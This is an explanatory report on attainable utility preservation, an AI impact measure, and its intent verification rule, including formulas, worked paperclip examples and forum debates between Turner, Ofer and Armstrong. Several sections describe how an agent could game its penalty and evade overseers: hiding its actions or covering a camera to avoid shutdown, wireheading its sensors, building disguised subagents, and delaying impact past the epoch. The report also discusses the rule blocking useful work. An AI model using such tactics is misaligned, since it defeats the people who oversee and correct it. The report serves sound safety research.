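# Intent verification in attainable utility preservation

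## The 2018 AUP agent and the known ways round its penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial agent. It penalizes the agent whenever an action changes how well the agent could achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the method in September 2018. The proposal included an extra rule, intent verification, meant to stop an agent from gaming the penalty.

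AUP is one of a family of proposals called impact measures. An impact measure estimates how much an agent's behavior changes the world, and designers subtract that number from the agent's score so that drastic changes lose it more points than they gain. Designers want this protection because people may fail to write down a goal that covers everything they care about, and a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal could do a great deal of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the aim as a powerful AI that will not modify the world extensively even when its goal is dangerous. Under a working measure, an agent with bad goals would still do harm, but only on a small scale.

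### Attainable utility and the penalty

At each discrete time step $t$, Turner's agent picks an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$. Its history, $h$, is the record of these actions and observations. A utility function $u$ maps a stretch of history to a number between 0 and 1, so a goal such as "make paperclips" is represented as a score for the agent's actions and observations. The null action $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If somebody switches the agent off, its history is blank from then on, and every utility function is 0 on any blank stretch.

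The agent has a primary goal, $u_A$, and a model $p$ that assigns probabilities to the next observation. With the model it can work out the attainable utility of any goal $u$ after an action:

$$Q_u(h\,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\Big[\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}\big[u(a_t o_t\ldots a_{t+m}o_{t+m})\big]\Big]\Big]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, weighted by $p$, over what the agent might observe next, and each maximum is over the actions it could take in response. Computer scientists call this alternation an $m$-step expectimax. $Q_u$ is the expected score on $u$ if the agent took $a_t$ now and acted optimally for $u$ afterwards. Turner compares $u$ to the dollars a person has, and $Q_u$ to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

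The penalty for an action at step $t+k$ of a plan is a weighted sum of changes in attainable utility:

$$\text{Penalty}(a_{t+k}) = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} w_u\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_\text{action})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_\text{inaction})\big]\Big|,\qquad w_u = 2^{-\ell(u)}$$

In the idealized version, the auxiliary goals $\mathcal{U}$ are all computable utility functions, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of the description of $u$, so simpler goals get more weight. The weights add up to no more than 1. No real machine could compute this sum, so a practical agent would track a short list of auxiliary goals. Turner guessed that for an advanced agent even a random list might be enough, since nearly all goals depend on the same resources and power.

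The formula uses absolute value bars because Turner counts gains as impact along with losses. An agent that spends all the available steel on paperclips becomes less able to do anything else, while one that seizes a power station becomes more able to do almost everything. The penalty applies to both because their actions move attainable utilities away from where inaction would leave them.

The two histories inside the bars differ by a single action. In $h_\text{inaction}$ the agent follows its plan up to the step before the action in question, then idles until the plan would have ended. In $h_\text{action}$ it takes that action too, then idles. Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The agent calculates the penalty for opening the door by comparing three idle steps with opening the door and idling for two. It calculates the penalty for walking by comparing opening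 the door and idling for two steps with opening, walking and idling for one. The baseline includes the earlier steps of the plan, so once the door is open, an open door is part of the default.

As a side effect of this arrangement, the agent tends to avoid plans that would do harm if it stopped halfway. Suppose it pushes a vase off a table and catches it before it breaks. The vase would break if the agent did nothing after the push, so the push receives the same penalty as breaking the vase. The catch changes the outcome back, so it receives about the same penalty again.

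If the agent idles until the end of the plan before measuring attainable utility, slow consequences have time to appear, but brief ones, such as a temporary self-improvement, might fade. Turner therefore has the agent also compute an immediate penalty, which counts attainable utility from the next step, and use the larger of the immediate and long-term penalties. The larger penalty could still miss some impact captured by the smaller one. Halving the agent's budget accounts for this, because the two penalties together never exceed twice the larger.

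### ImpactUnit, the budget and the epoch

A raw penalty of 0.03 means little by itself. To give it a scale, Turner imagines a device that, on a signal from the agent, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The immediate penalty of sending that signal is the ImpactUnit, which the agent estimates afresh at every step. In case this reference action happens to have an unusually large effect, the agent can take the smallest non-zero value across 50 similar actions, and then the smallest it has ever computed. The designers choose a whole number $N$, the number of such units that the agent may spend. The agent then scores a plan by

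$$u'_A = u_A-\frac{1}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\text{Penalty}(a_{t+k})$$

Turner advises starting with a small $N$, raising it slowly until the agent is useful, and then stopping. A weakness of this advice is that nobody knows in advance what the next increase will allow. People are also bad at stopping when they want the agent to do a little more.

The agent plans within an epoch, a fixed period much longer than any plan the designers have in mind (Turner suggests 100 years). At each step it finds the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes that plan's first action. Penalties have to accumulate over the epoch. Suppose the agent expects pressing a button to bring 0.5 utility for a penalty of 0.1. If the button keeps failing and the agent ignores past penalties, it will expect a net gain at every step and keep pressing, possibly forever. The final version of the score, $u''_A$,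 therefore subtracts the penalties already incurred from every plan except pure inaction. The total resets when a new epoch begins, and the horizon $m$ must be at least as long as the epoch.

In Turner's smallest example, an agent in a grid stands next to a bucket of red paint and above a closet with a one-way door. It can knock over the bucket (which paints the neighboring square), enter the closet or do nothing. There are four auxiliary goals, each with weight 1/4: the square is painted, the square is not painted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is not in the closet. The primary goal is for the square to be painted, $N$ is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5.

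| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score on primary goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final utility | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Painting rules out one of the four goals, so the penalty is 1/4. Dividing by the ImpactUnit of 0.5 doubles that to 1/2, and the final utility is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet rules out two goals and earns nothing, so its final utility is −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then does nothing. This result depends on the ImpactUnit. If it were 0.2, the scaled penalty for painting would be 1.25, the final utility would be −0.25, and the agent would not paint.

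That last case is an instance of a general bound. Utility on the primary goal never exceeds 1, and later steps can only add to the penalties, so any plan containing an action with a scaled penalty above 1 scores below zero. Doing nothing always scores at least zero, so the agent will never take such an action. Turner applies the bound to an agent that expects a human to switch it off with 95% probability. Disabling the off-switch would raise three auxiliary goals from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, for a penalty of 0.95. With ImpactUnit again at 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone, even if being switched off prevents it from achieving its primary goal.

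The bound also explains why the agent assigns a penalty of 1.01 wherever Turner wants a flat prohibition, since the number only has to be slightly more than 1. The 1.01 must be a scaled penalty, because dividing it by a large enough $N$ × ImpactUnit would allow the forbidden action again. The agent assigns this penalty to any action that it expects to raise ImpactUnit, because a larger unit would reduce the scaled penalties for all other actions. As a failsafe, it also assigns 1.01 to every action except the null action if ImpactUnit is zero, because it then has no unit for scaling penalties.

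### Gaming the penalty

Turner proved that an agent cannot change the attainable utility of its primary goal, relative to doing nothing, without also changing that of some other goal. The theorem assumes that the auxiliary goals include all computable utility functions, and it can fail for a narrower set. For example, if all the vases in a room are broken beyond repair and every auxiliary goal gives 0 to any world with a broken vase, then no action changes any of the auxiliary attainable utilities, and the penalty is zero whatever the agent does. Even with the full set, the theorem does not establish how large the penalty must be. A clever agent always has a reason to look for ways to make it small, and by the time of the 2018 proposal Turner and others had found several.

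The formula does prevent one simple way of undoing a penalty. Suppose designers reward an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under some impact measures, the agent would rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, leaving the world as it would have been without the agent. Turner calls this ex post offsetting and proves that it cannot benefit an AUP agent. The total penalty is a sum of absolute values, so no further action can reduce it. When the agent considers putting the vase back, the baseline is already a world with the vase off the belt, so returning it counts as a new change and adds to the penalty.

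In ex ante offsetting, the agent gets round this proof by acting early to reduce the penalty for a later step. Say that a profitable action would provoke a strong human reaction and carry a scaled penalty of 0.6. The agent first takes a penalty of 0.05 to make sure the reaction will be mild, after which the same action carries a penalty of 0.1. Its running total goes from 0.05 to 0.15 and never falls, as the proof requires, but it is still 0.45 lower than the penalty for acting without preparation. The agent exploits the moving baseline, since each penalty compares two futures that both start from the history so far, and the agent's own actions shape that history.

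The agent can also use a device that, at the press of one button, rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt. The agent then collects its reward without taking the second action itself. Turner found it hard to say exactly what is wrong here, because a ban on setting chains of events in motion would also ban most useful work. For example, an agent that builds a self-driving car to take someone to the office could hardly function if each movement of the car counted as a separate action with its own penalty.

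Observational wireheading exploits the fact that each $u$ scores actions and observations, so attainable utility depends on what the agent could get its sensors to report. The agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing. To compute $Q_u$ for an auxiliary goal, the agent considers a future in which it switches to that goal and pursues it as well as possible. In that future, the device detects the switch and feeds the sensors whatever observations keep the score where inaction would have left it. If a goal had an attainable utility of 0.7 before the agent took over a factory, it still has 0.7 afterwards, so the difference inside the absolute value bars is zero. The real agent keeps pursuing $u_A$, the device does not interfere, and taking over the factory incurs almost no penalty. Stuart Armstrong worked out a formal version of this scheme soon after Turner's proposal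 appeared.

The time limits in the formula allow impact shunting, in which the agent uses some mechanism to delay the impact of its plan until after the epoch, when the tally of past penalties has reset. A short delay may not be enough, because the long-term penalty covers $m$ steps beyond the end of the plan. If the delay outlasts that horizon too, the effect no longer figures in either attainable utility, and the agent is not penalized for it. Turner acknowledged a milder form of this problem, in which the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as an epoch nears its end, so an agent might wait until late in the epoch to act. Lengthening the epoch without limit would probably not help, because in the real world it would tend to push the long-term ImpactUnit towards zero, and at zero the failsafe stops the agent from acting at all.

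Turner's last entry is clinginess and concealment. The expectations in the penalty cover everything the agent's model predicts, including how people will respond to its actions. If people would respond to an action by changing a great deal, the action incurs a larger penalty. The agent can reduce this penalty by restraining people (clinginess) or by keeping them from noticing what it does (concealment). Restraining them reduces the penalty only if the agent does it before acting, because afterwards their response is already part of the inaction baseline.

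The possibility of shutdown gives the agent an especially strong incentive to hide its actions. If an action would lead people to switch the agent off when they otherwise would not have, every attainable utility falls to zero and the penalty reaches its maximum. Turner counted this in AUP's favor, since it gives an agent a reason to avoid whatever its overseers would disapprove of. But an agent can avoid the penalty just as well by hiding what it does from them, and Turner granted that it would do small bad things only when practically sure that nobody would find out.

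## How intent verification tests each action

Most of the tactics for gaming the penalty require the agent to spend time on something other than its goal. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, built intent verification on this observation. His premise is that an agent working towards $u_A$ should take an action only if, according to its own model, the action makes $u_A$ more attainable than doing nothing would. If a plan serves only $u_A$, every action in it should contribute to $u_A$, however finely one divides the plan. Turner suspected that this is the simple boundary between undesirable ex ante offsetting and ordinary planning, because an offsetting agent takes actions that don't really move it towards $u_A$.

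### Q^epoch and the comparison with doing nothing

To turn the premise into a rule, Turner defined the attainable utility of a goal over the current epoch:

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u}(h_{<t}a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\Big[\cdots\max_{a_{T(t)}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{T(t)}}\big[u(h_{1:T(t)})\big]\Big]\Big]$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $T(t)$ is the last step of the current epoch, and $h_{1:T(t)}$ is the history from the first step through step $T(t)$. The averages and maxima are computed as in the penalty's $Q_u$.

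$Q_u$ covers only what happens from step $t$ onwards and extends $m$ steps ahead, whereas $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ covers everything since the beginning and stops at the end of the epoch. If the agent has already made ten paperclips, they count towards $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ whatever it does next.

Intent verification uses this quantity for the primary goal alone. In the version for fine-grained actions (single small movements, say), the agent may take a non-null action $a_t$ only if

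$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h_{<t}a_t) > Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h_{<t}\varnothing)$$

The agent compares how much $u_A$ it could attain by the end of the epoch if it took the action now with how much it could attain if it took the null action instead. It makes this comparison immediately after the step, without first idling to the end of its plan as it does for the long-term penalty. If the action gives a lower or equal value, the agent assigns it a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. An action that passes still incurs the ordinary penalty for changing the attainable utility of the auxiliary goals.

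Each maximum in the formula is taken over $u_A$ with no penalty subtracted, so both sides of the comparison assume that an unpenalized $u_A$-maximizer takes over after the first step. The real agent maximizes $u''_A$ and may behave quite differently. Even if it plans to make a single paperclip and then stop, it has to compare the totals that an unrestrained paperclip maximizer could reach from each starting point.

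This assumption also lets the rule catch gaming. Because the maximizer that takes over faces no penalty, a step that only reduces later penalties leaves it no better off than idling would, so the step fails the test.

### A paperclip example

In an example invented for this report, an epoch lasts 100 steps, a paperclip takes five actions to make, and the agent can keep a half-finished clip for later. It cannot speed up production or acquire more machines. At the first step it can start a clip, do nothing, or build a one-step device that will hide most of the impact of its later work. Each finished clip adds 0.04 to $u_A$.

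| First action | Clips attainable by the end of the epoch | $Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a clip | 20 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Do nothing | 19 | 0.76 | Always available |
| Build the device | 19 | 0.76 | Penalty of 1.01 |

After starting a clip, the maximizer has 99 steps left. It needs four to finish that clip and can use the other 95 to make 19 more. After an idle step it also has 99 steps left, but they are enough for only 19 clips, with four steps left over. Building the device also uses a step without starting a clip, so it ties with doing nothing and fails the test.

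The later steps of making a clip also pass. Once the agent has taken the first of the five actions, continuing keeps 20 clips attainable, while a pause reduces the total to 19. The pause loses a clip only because 100 steps are exactly enough to make 20.

Now suppose that each clip carries a scaled penalty of 0.03, that the device would cut this to 0.01, and that building it would ordinarily carry a penalty of 0.02. Making 20 clips without the device is worth 20 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.20. Without intent verification, building the device and then making 19 clips is worth 19 × (0.04 − 0.01) − 0.02 = 0.55, so the agent builds it. Intent verification raises the penalty for building the device to 1.01, which lowers the value of that plan to −0.44. The agent then makes the 20 clips and incurs the full penalty for them.

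### When actions are coarse

The comparison works less well if one action covers a lot of activity, as in Turner's example "go to the store and buy food". An agent with such actions could make a plan that includes something like ex ante offsetting even though every action passes, because the useful part of an action can make up for the part that only reduces the penalty.

In the paperclip example, suppose the agent now chooses each action for a block of ten old steps. In the first block, it could make two clips, or make one clip and spend the other five steps on a larger device. Making two clips leaves a total of 20 clips attainable, the mixed action leaves 19, and doing nothing leaves 18. The mixed action passes because it leaves a higher total than doing nothing, even though half of it goes into the device.

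For this situation Turner suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent considers only the action with the highest $Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}$ and the null action. In the example, the agent could make two clips or stop, but could no longer take the mixed action. Turner described this behavior as riding the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful. The agent follows an unpenalized maximizer's plan one action at a time and idles as soon as the penalty for the next action would exceed its value.

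Turner also considered allowing actions that are nearly the best, but did not say how near. In the example, a tolerance of one clip would readmit the mixed action. He presented all of this as a direction to explore and did not settle on a definition. In later discussion of the post, he called the fine-grained test the more useful of the two and said working with such coarse actions did not make much sense.

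### The known tactics under the test

The fine-grained test can rule out a bad plan by forbidding just one of its actions. Turner conjectured that, with sufficiently fine-grained actions, each of the tactics he knew of would include at least one step that does not really help $u_A$. The conjecture is more convincing for some tactics than for others.

Intent verification looks strongest against observational wireheading. An agent would need many steps to build a device that controls the sensors whenever it turns to an auxiliary goal. A maximizer of $u_A$ never turns to an auxiliary goal, so it would never trigger the device and would only lose the time spent building it. Those steps fail the test for the same reason as the device in the paperclip example.

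Whether ex ante offsetting passes depends on what the early step accomplishes. Suppose people would respond to the agent's project by reorganizing their own affairs, which would increase the penalty but not affect paperclip production. Calming them in advance wouldn't help an unpenalized maximizer make more paperclips, so the step fails. If they would instead respond by cutting off the agent's wire, calming them makes more paperclips attainable, and the step can pass.

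This difficulty is more serious for clinginess and concealment, because people often react to a harmful project by trying to stop it. Suppose that, in the 100-step example, overseers will shut the machine down after ten clips unless the agent covers a camera, which takes one step and is possible only at the start. Covering the camera leaves 19 clips attainable and doing nothing leaves ten, so the test allows the agent to cover it. The ordinary penalty may also be small, since an agent that covers a camera and then idles changes very little. Turner's conjecture looks weakest here, because the agent has a reason to hide its activity even without an impact penalty.

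Impact shunting fails if the agent has to build a separate mechanism to delay its plan's consequences, because building the mechanism takes time and produces no paperclips. Delaying the paperclips along with the side effects also fails, because $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ counts nothing after the epoch ends. But some consequences arrive late without any effort by the agent. If the most efficient way of making paperclips contaminates groundwater a century later, an unpenalized maximizer would choose that method anyway. Intent verification gives no protection in this case because every step helps make paperclips.

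Turner also applied the rule to an unusual kind of self-improvement. He expected the ordinary penalty to catch general self-improvement, because an agent that becomes more capable at any point in the epoch becomes better at achieving nearly every goal. An agent might avoid that penalty by designing an upgrade that works only while it is maximizing $u''_A$. The upgrade would switch off whenever the agent imagined pursuing an auxiliary goal, so its attainable utility for those goals would not change.

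Such an upgrade would also switch off for the imaginary, unpenalized maximizer of $u_A$. Suppose it takes one step to install and cuts the work for a paperclip from five actions to four. The real agent could make 24 clips in the remaining 99 steps, but the maximizer could still make only 19, the same as after doing nothing. The installation therefore fails the test, as Turner said it seemed to.

### What Turner rested on the rule

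In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner listed properties that a good impact measure should have and put a check mark beside each one he thought AUP satisfied. A check mark could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Intent verification supported three of the check marks.

The measure was not supposed to encourage offsetting. Turner had a proof for ex post offsetting, but for ex ante offsetting he relied on intent verification, which he said appeared to remove the incentive. He also relied on it to argue that AUP avoids clinginess. The moving baseline and the ex post proof removed some of an agent's reasons to restrain people, and intent verification was supposed to stop it from restraining them in advance.

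Turner's case for robustness relied most on this rule. By robustness he meant that the measure should penalize any objectively impactful action, and that nobody should need a complete list of failure modes to trust it. He acknowledged that his theorem about unavoidable changes in attainable utility was not enough to establish this. He described intent verification as the most likely path to a decisive formal argument that the standard failure modes of impact measures do not apply to AUP, and he left another safeguard out of the post because intent verification seemed to make it unnecessary. His case also included two weaker considerations, the agent's reluctance to do things that would get it switched off and the resources it would have to use on any elaborate trick.

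None of the theorems in the post covers intent verification. Turner only speculated that the rule would robustly eliminate strange behavior. He also warned that even the fine-grained version might be too strict, though he preferred that to a rule that was too lax.

His first open question was whether the simple comparison is sufficient, or whether designers should require the penalized agent's preferences to match an unpenalized maximizer's more closely. He also asked whether some bad behavior might appeal to both agents and escape the penalty and intent verification. Covering the camera could be an example if its ordinary penalty is small enough.

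Intent verification works best when actions are very small, but dividing an action into smaller ones can only increase the total penalty. Suppose that an action raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.5 to 0.7 and then lowers it to 0.6. The total change is 0.1 if this is measured as one action, but 0.3 (0.2 plus 0.1) if it is measured as two. Some people had told Turner that the penalty should be the same either way, and he asked whether this was necessary given intent verification. He knew of ways to make the penalties closer, such as penalizing only the difference made by a whole plan, but an agent using them would not evaluate a plan consistently from one step to the next.

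### The gridworld experiments

Turner tested AUP in seven gridworlds, small simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares. He compared the AUP agent with one that only maximizes reward.

| Gridworld | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Sokoban | Reach the goal without irreversibly pushing a block into a corner |
| Vase | Reach the goal without breaking a vase |
| Beware of Dog | Reach the goal without running over a moving dog |
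| Burning Building | Leave an obstacle unbroken unless the building is on fire |
| Sushi | Reach the goal without stopping a person from eating sushi |
| Conveyor Belt | Take a vase off the belt for a reward and not put it back |
| Survival Incentive | Avoid disabling the off-switch in order to reach the goal |

One version of the AUP agent planned ahead using the simulator. Each of its auxiliary goals was an indicator function that scored 1 for a particular state of the board. In Beware of Dog, this agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path, because crossing earlier and then idling would have put it in the dog's way. Another version, which learned its attainable utilities by trial and error, had trouble in Beware of Dog and Survival Incentive because it could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

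Turner thought the results supported the basic premises of AUP, but that only Survival Incentive really showed AUP's advantages. He expected relative reachability, a rival measure that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, to pass the other six.

The experiments provide little evidence about intent verification. Turner did not mention the rule when he described the runs, and it does not appear in the README of *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the method's code repository. Whether the code includes it is unconfirmed. The environments would also have been a weak test of the rule. The README describes grids of at most ten by ten squares, five actions (four directions and a no-op) and episodes of no more than 20 steps. Conveyor Belt tests only ex post offsetting, which the penalty already discourages without the rule. None of the seven worlds gives the agent a device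 for controlling its own observations or a way to delay its impact until a later epoch.

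## Objections: useful actions blocked and harmful plans passed

Turner posted his proposal on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as TurnTrout. In the discussions, some readers argued that intent verification would forbid most useful work, and others thought that harmful plans could still get past it.

### When seizing control is the best plan

In the test, an unpenalized maximizer hypothetically takes over after each action. A commenter called Ofer argued that if the agent is capable enough, this maximizer's best plan may be to seize control of far more resources, whatever the first action was. A small piece of ordinary work would then be worth nothing to the maximizer, which would abandon it to seize those resources.

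Ofer gave no figures, but we can illustrate with numbers by extending the paperclip example. Suppose the epoch again lasts 100 steps and making a clip takes five actions. This agent can also spend 20 steps seizing control of a country's factories, after which it makes 10 clips for each step it spends running them. Each clip adds 0.001 to $u_A$, so the total stays below 1.

| First action | What the maximizer does with the other 99 steps | Clips attainable | Result |
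|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Seizes control in 20 steps, runs the factories for 79 | 790 | Always available |
| Start a clip | Abandons the clip, seizes control in 20 steps, runs the factories for 79 | 790 | Penalty of 1.01 |
| Start seizing control | Finishes in 19 steps, runs the factories for 80 | 800 | Passes |

The maximizer abandons the clip because finishing it would take four more steps, each worth 10 clips later. Starting a clip therefore scores the same as doing nothing and fails intent verification, while the first step towards seizing control passes. Only the ordinary penalty can stop the agent from taking that step.

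If the penalty does stop it, the agent idles for 80 steps. With 20 steps left, it is too late to gain anything by seizing control, so making clips by hand becomes the maximizer's best plan and the test allows it. The agent makes four clips in the whole epoch, compared with 20 for an agent that could not seize control.

Turner replied that useful actions should often pass, since making a paperclip now leads to more paperclips by the end of the epoch than doing nothing now. This is true if a single action makes a whole clip, because the agent then ends with 791 clips instead of 790. Ofer answered that when a clip takes five actions, the test might allow only the one that completes it. The agent never reaches that action, because its first action fails the test. Turner's example therefore fails with the small actions he wanted so that the rule could expose gaming.

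Turner did not dispute that the rule would block some good actions. He said that if it blocked too many, designers could make it a little more lenient, having already done the seemingly harder job of stopping malignant behavior. Ofer compared this with a filter that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and allows an action only if the number exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at 1, the filter stops all bad behavior, and lowering the threshold makes it more lenient, but the filter isn't useful at any setting. Turner called the comparison a strawman. Ofer apologized for the way it came across and said he only meant to show that Turner's argument lacked a reason to think that a relaxed rule would admit good actions before bad ones.

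The factory example supports Ofer here. A one-step device for hiding later impact would leave 790 clips attainable, the same number as starting a clip. If designers allow ties so that the agent can start a clip, they allow the device too. No threshold on $Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}$ separates the two actions, so a more lenient rule would have to use other information about them.

Another commenter sided with Ofer and thought it far from obvious that AUP could be made lenient enough to be useful without also allowing malignant behavior. A reader of the original post had similarly objected that a penalty that is always 1.01 would satisfy every property on Turner's list except the requirement that the measure rest on a natural concept, and wanted usefulness added to the list.

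Turner also returned to his idea that the agent could follow the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful. He suggested that the agent might repeat the early, favorable part of that plan over and over. Ofer objected that if the plan begins with an unsafe grab for resources, the agent can't follow even the start of it. In the factory example, the first 20 steps of the optimal plan produce no clips, so there is nothing worth repeating. Turner thought the agent might still get some good behavior by stopping before it completed any such grab, but he called this speculation. He concluded that AUP could seemingly do every task in at least one way, and that the remaining work was to increase the number of ways.

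### The delay device

The argument about useful actions grew out of Ofer's scheme for evading the ordinary penalty. Suppose an agent can seize control in 100 steps, and a maximizer of any goal would begin by doing so. The agent first activates a device that will delay it by one step unless it idles at some point during the next 100 steps. It now gains control after 101 steps whether it works without pause or idles once. At each step, the next action and the null action leave every goal equally attainable, so the immediate penalty is zero.

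Turner accepted that this would defeat the immediate penalty. He did not think it would defeat the long-term penalty, for which the agent measures attainable utility after idling until the end of the epoch. He added that intent verification would stop the agent from building the device anyway, because building it would waste resources and delay the best plan for maximizing $u_A$.

He later noticed that the rule would also forbid all 100 steps of the takeover, since the device makes each one tie with idling. He then suggested a way round this himself. If the device causes the delay only with probability $p$, each step is slightly better than idling, and the total immediate penalty becomes

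$$\big(100(1-p)+p\big)\times\text{the penalty for one step of the takeover}$$

The last $p$ accounts for building the device. When $p$ is 0.99, the agent incurs a total of 1.99 such penalties, compared with 100 without the device. But the agent still has to build the device, and Turner maintained that the rule forbids this.

Ofer proposed a second device to deal with the long-term penalty. It would start undoing the agent's impact if the agent ever began to idle until the end of the epoch. The long-term calculation would then include the cleanup, but the real agent would keep its gains because it never idles for that long. Turner answered that a cleanup uses energy and usually adds to the impact. He also called the device obvious offsetting, which intent verification would catch. Ofer did not accept intent verification as an answer to either device, because a rule that blocks useful work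 along with the tricks cannot be relied on to filter actions. Turner's defense against both devices therefore depended on their unsettled dispute about leniency.

### Waiting until the last moment

Intent verification can delay useful work even when seizing control is impossible. One commenter asked whether an agent that fully understands its deterministic world would wait until the last step at which its plan could still succeed completely. If the agent can start later and get the same result, starting now is no better than doing nothing, so the first action fails verification.

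The original 100-step example, with no factories to seize, shows the effect on a small scale. With 99 steps left instead of 100, the agent can make 19 clips whether it starts one now or idles, so it has to wait. It waits four steps, until it has 95 left and idling again would mean one fewer clip. If its goal were a single clip, it would idle for 95 steps and make the clip in the last five.

Turner at first said he did not think this would happen in general, though it might if the agent was certain it could finish later, waiting carried no penalty, and $u_A$ was indifferent to the delay. The commenter then asked for a counterexample in a deterministic, known environment. Turner agreed that the claim held in such environments but said he did not expect them to be common.

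A little uncertainty removes the problem. Suppose the agent wants one clip and the machine has a 1% chance of breaking permanently at every step, whether or not it is running. If the agent starts now, it succeeds with probability $0.99^5$, or about 0.951. If it waits one step, the probability falls to $0.99^6$, or about 0.941, so starting now passes intent verification.

Turner considered the waiting harmless even when the agent was wrongly certain, because the agent would start acting once it realized its error. But waiting is harmless only if the agent finds out in time. If the machine breaks at step 50 while the agent is waiting for step 96, the agent learns of its mistake too late to make anything. The delay also moves the agent's work towards the end of the epoch, where the penalty is weaker.

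### Armstrong's subagent

Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could transform the world through a subagent while incurring almost no penalty. In his formal model, the agent has two special actions besides $\varnothing$. One has a different name but the same effects as doing nothing. The other, if taken on the first turn, creates a subagent that maximizes $u_A$ in the outside world while keeping the agent's own observations as they would have been.

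His proof uses the fact that the auxiliary goals score records of actions and observations. The two special actions, creating the subagent and doing nothing under another name, lead to the same observations, so the records differ only in the name of the first action. For any goal that gives a point for one name, a mirror-image goal of about the same simplicity gives a point for the other. If both goals have weight 1/8, creating the subagent raises only the first goal's score by 1 and doing nothing under another name raises only the second's by 1, so each action incurs a penalty of 1/8. Over the full set of goals, the two penalties are about equal, although creating the subagent is nearly as disruptive as possible and the other action changes nothing.

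Armstrong suggested repairing AUP by replacing its auxiliary goals with ones that measure large effects on the world itself. He noted that this would bring AUP close to an earlier approach of his, which defines low impact through a thorough selection of important variables. Turner had hoped to avoid making such a selection.

Turner recognized the scheme as observational wireheading, which Daniel Demski had suggested to him that summer, and said that intent verification seemed to prevent it. If actions are small, the agent would need many steps that do not help $u_A$. If actions are coarse, a disguised subagent is less effective than taking over directly, because the disguise uses resources, so the stricter rule excludes the subagent. The ordinary penalty then rules out the direct takeover.

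In Armstrong's model, however, the agent creates the subagent in a single action. Suppose the agent can attain 790 clips if it idles, 795 if it creates a disguised subagent, and 800 if it creates an undisguised one. Creating the disguised subagent in one step passes the fine-grained test. If the agent has to build the subagent first and disguise it afterwards, the second step lowers the attainable total from 800 to 795 and fails. Turner's reply for small actions therefore works only if the agent cannot get the subagent's help and the disguise in the same action.

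### Whether honest restraint passes

Armstrong then asked how the rule would distinguish this scheme from honest restraint, since an agent that keeps its impact low also does less for $u_A$ than it could. In his view, one can divide any suboptimal action into a part that increases $u_A$ and a part that decreases it. For example, a robot fetching coffee does that task less well if it takes care not to crush a baby. With small enough actions, every suboptimal plan would therefore contain steps that reduce $u_A$, and intent verification would forbid both restraint and wireheading.

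Turner answered that the test compares each action with doing nothing, and that some suboptimal actions, such as making one paperclip, are better than nothing. His reply refutes the claim that every suboptimal plan contains a forbidden step. In the original 100-step example, an agent can make one clip and then stop. The five actions that make the clip each pass the test and stopping is always allowed, so the whole plan passes even though it makes 19 fewer clips than the optimal plan.

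The coffee robot example shows that part of Armstrong's objection still stands. Suppose the robot is ten moves from the coffee machine, a baby lies on the straight route, and the way round takes 12 moves, starting with a sidestep. The robot's goal rewards early coffee and includes no penalty for hitting the baby. After the sidestep, the robot is still 11 moves away, so it arrives at step 12. If it idles for one step instead, an unpenalized maximizer can then drive straight ahead and arrive at step 11. The sidestep is therefore worse for the goal than doing nothing and fails intent verification, so the robot may stand still but may not go round the baby.

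Turner answered that people might switch the robot off if it did not avoid the baby. A maximizer that expected this would also take the long way around her. It would arrive at step 13 after idling and at step 12 after the sidestep, so the sidestep would pass verification. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby is then the optimal decision, and his objection concerned suboptimal ones.

He offered another case, in which a machine takes an order for one paperclip and asks the agent to confirm that it wants no more. Whether confirming passes depends on what the machine does if the agent doesn't answer. Suppose the machine accepts a single order of up to 20 clips. If the machine waits indefinitely, a maximizer could still change the order to 20 after a pause. Confirming would limit it to one clip, so confirming fails. If the machine instead cancels unconfirmed orders and shuts down, not answering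 would leave the maximizer with no clips, so confirming passes. Under intent verification, an agent can always restrain itself by stopping, but often can't by taking an active step to limit the result.

Turner called it an open question how many low-impact plans would pass the test, and invited suggestions for relaxing it. Armstrong proposed that they talk directly, Turner agreed, and the public exchange ended there.

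### Harmful steps that help a little

The opposite worry is that a harmful action might pass because it slightly helps the agent's goal. A commenter in a discussion of what impact measures should achieve pointed out that an action can really help a tiny amount while also having other effects. This matters most when the agent has no other way left to improve the outcome.

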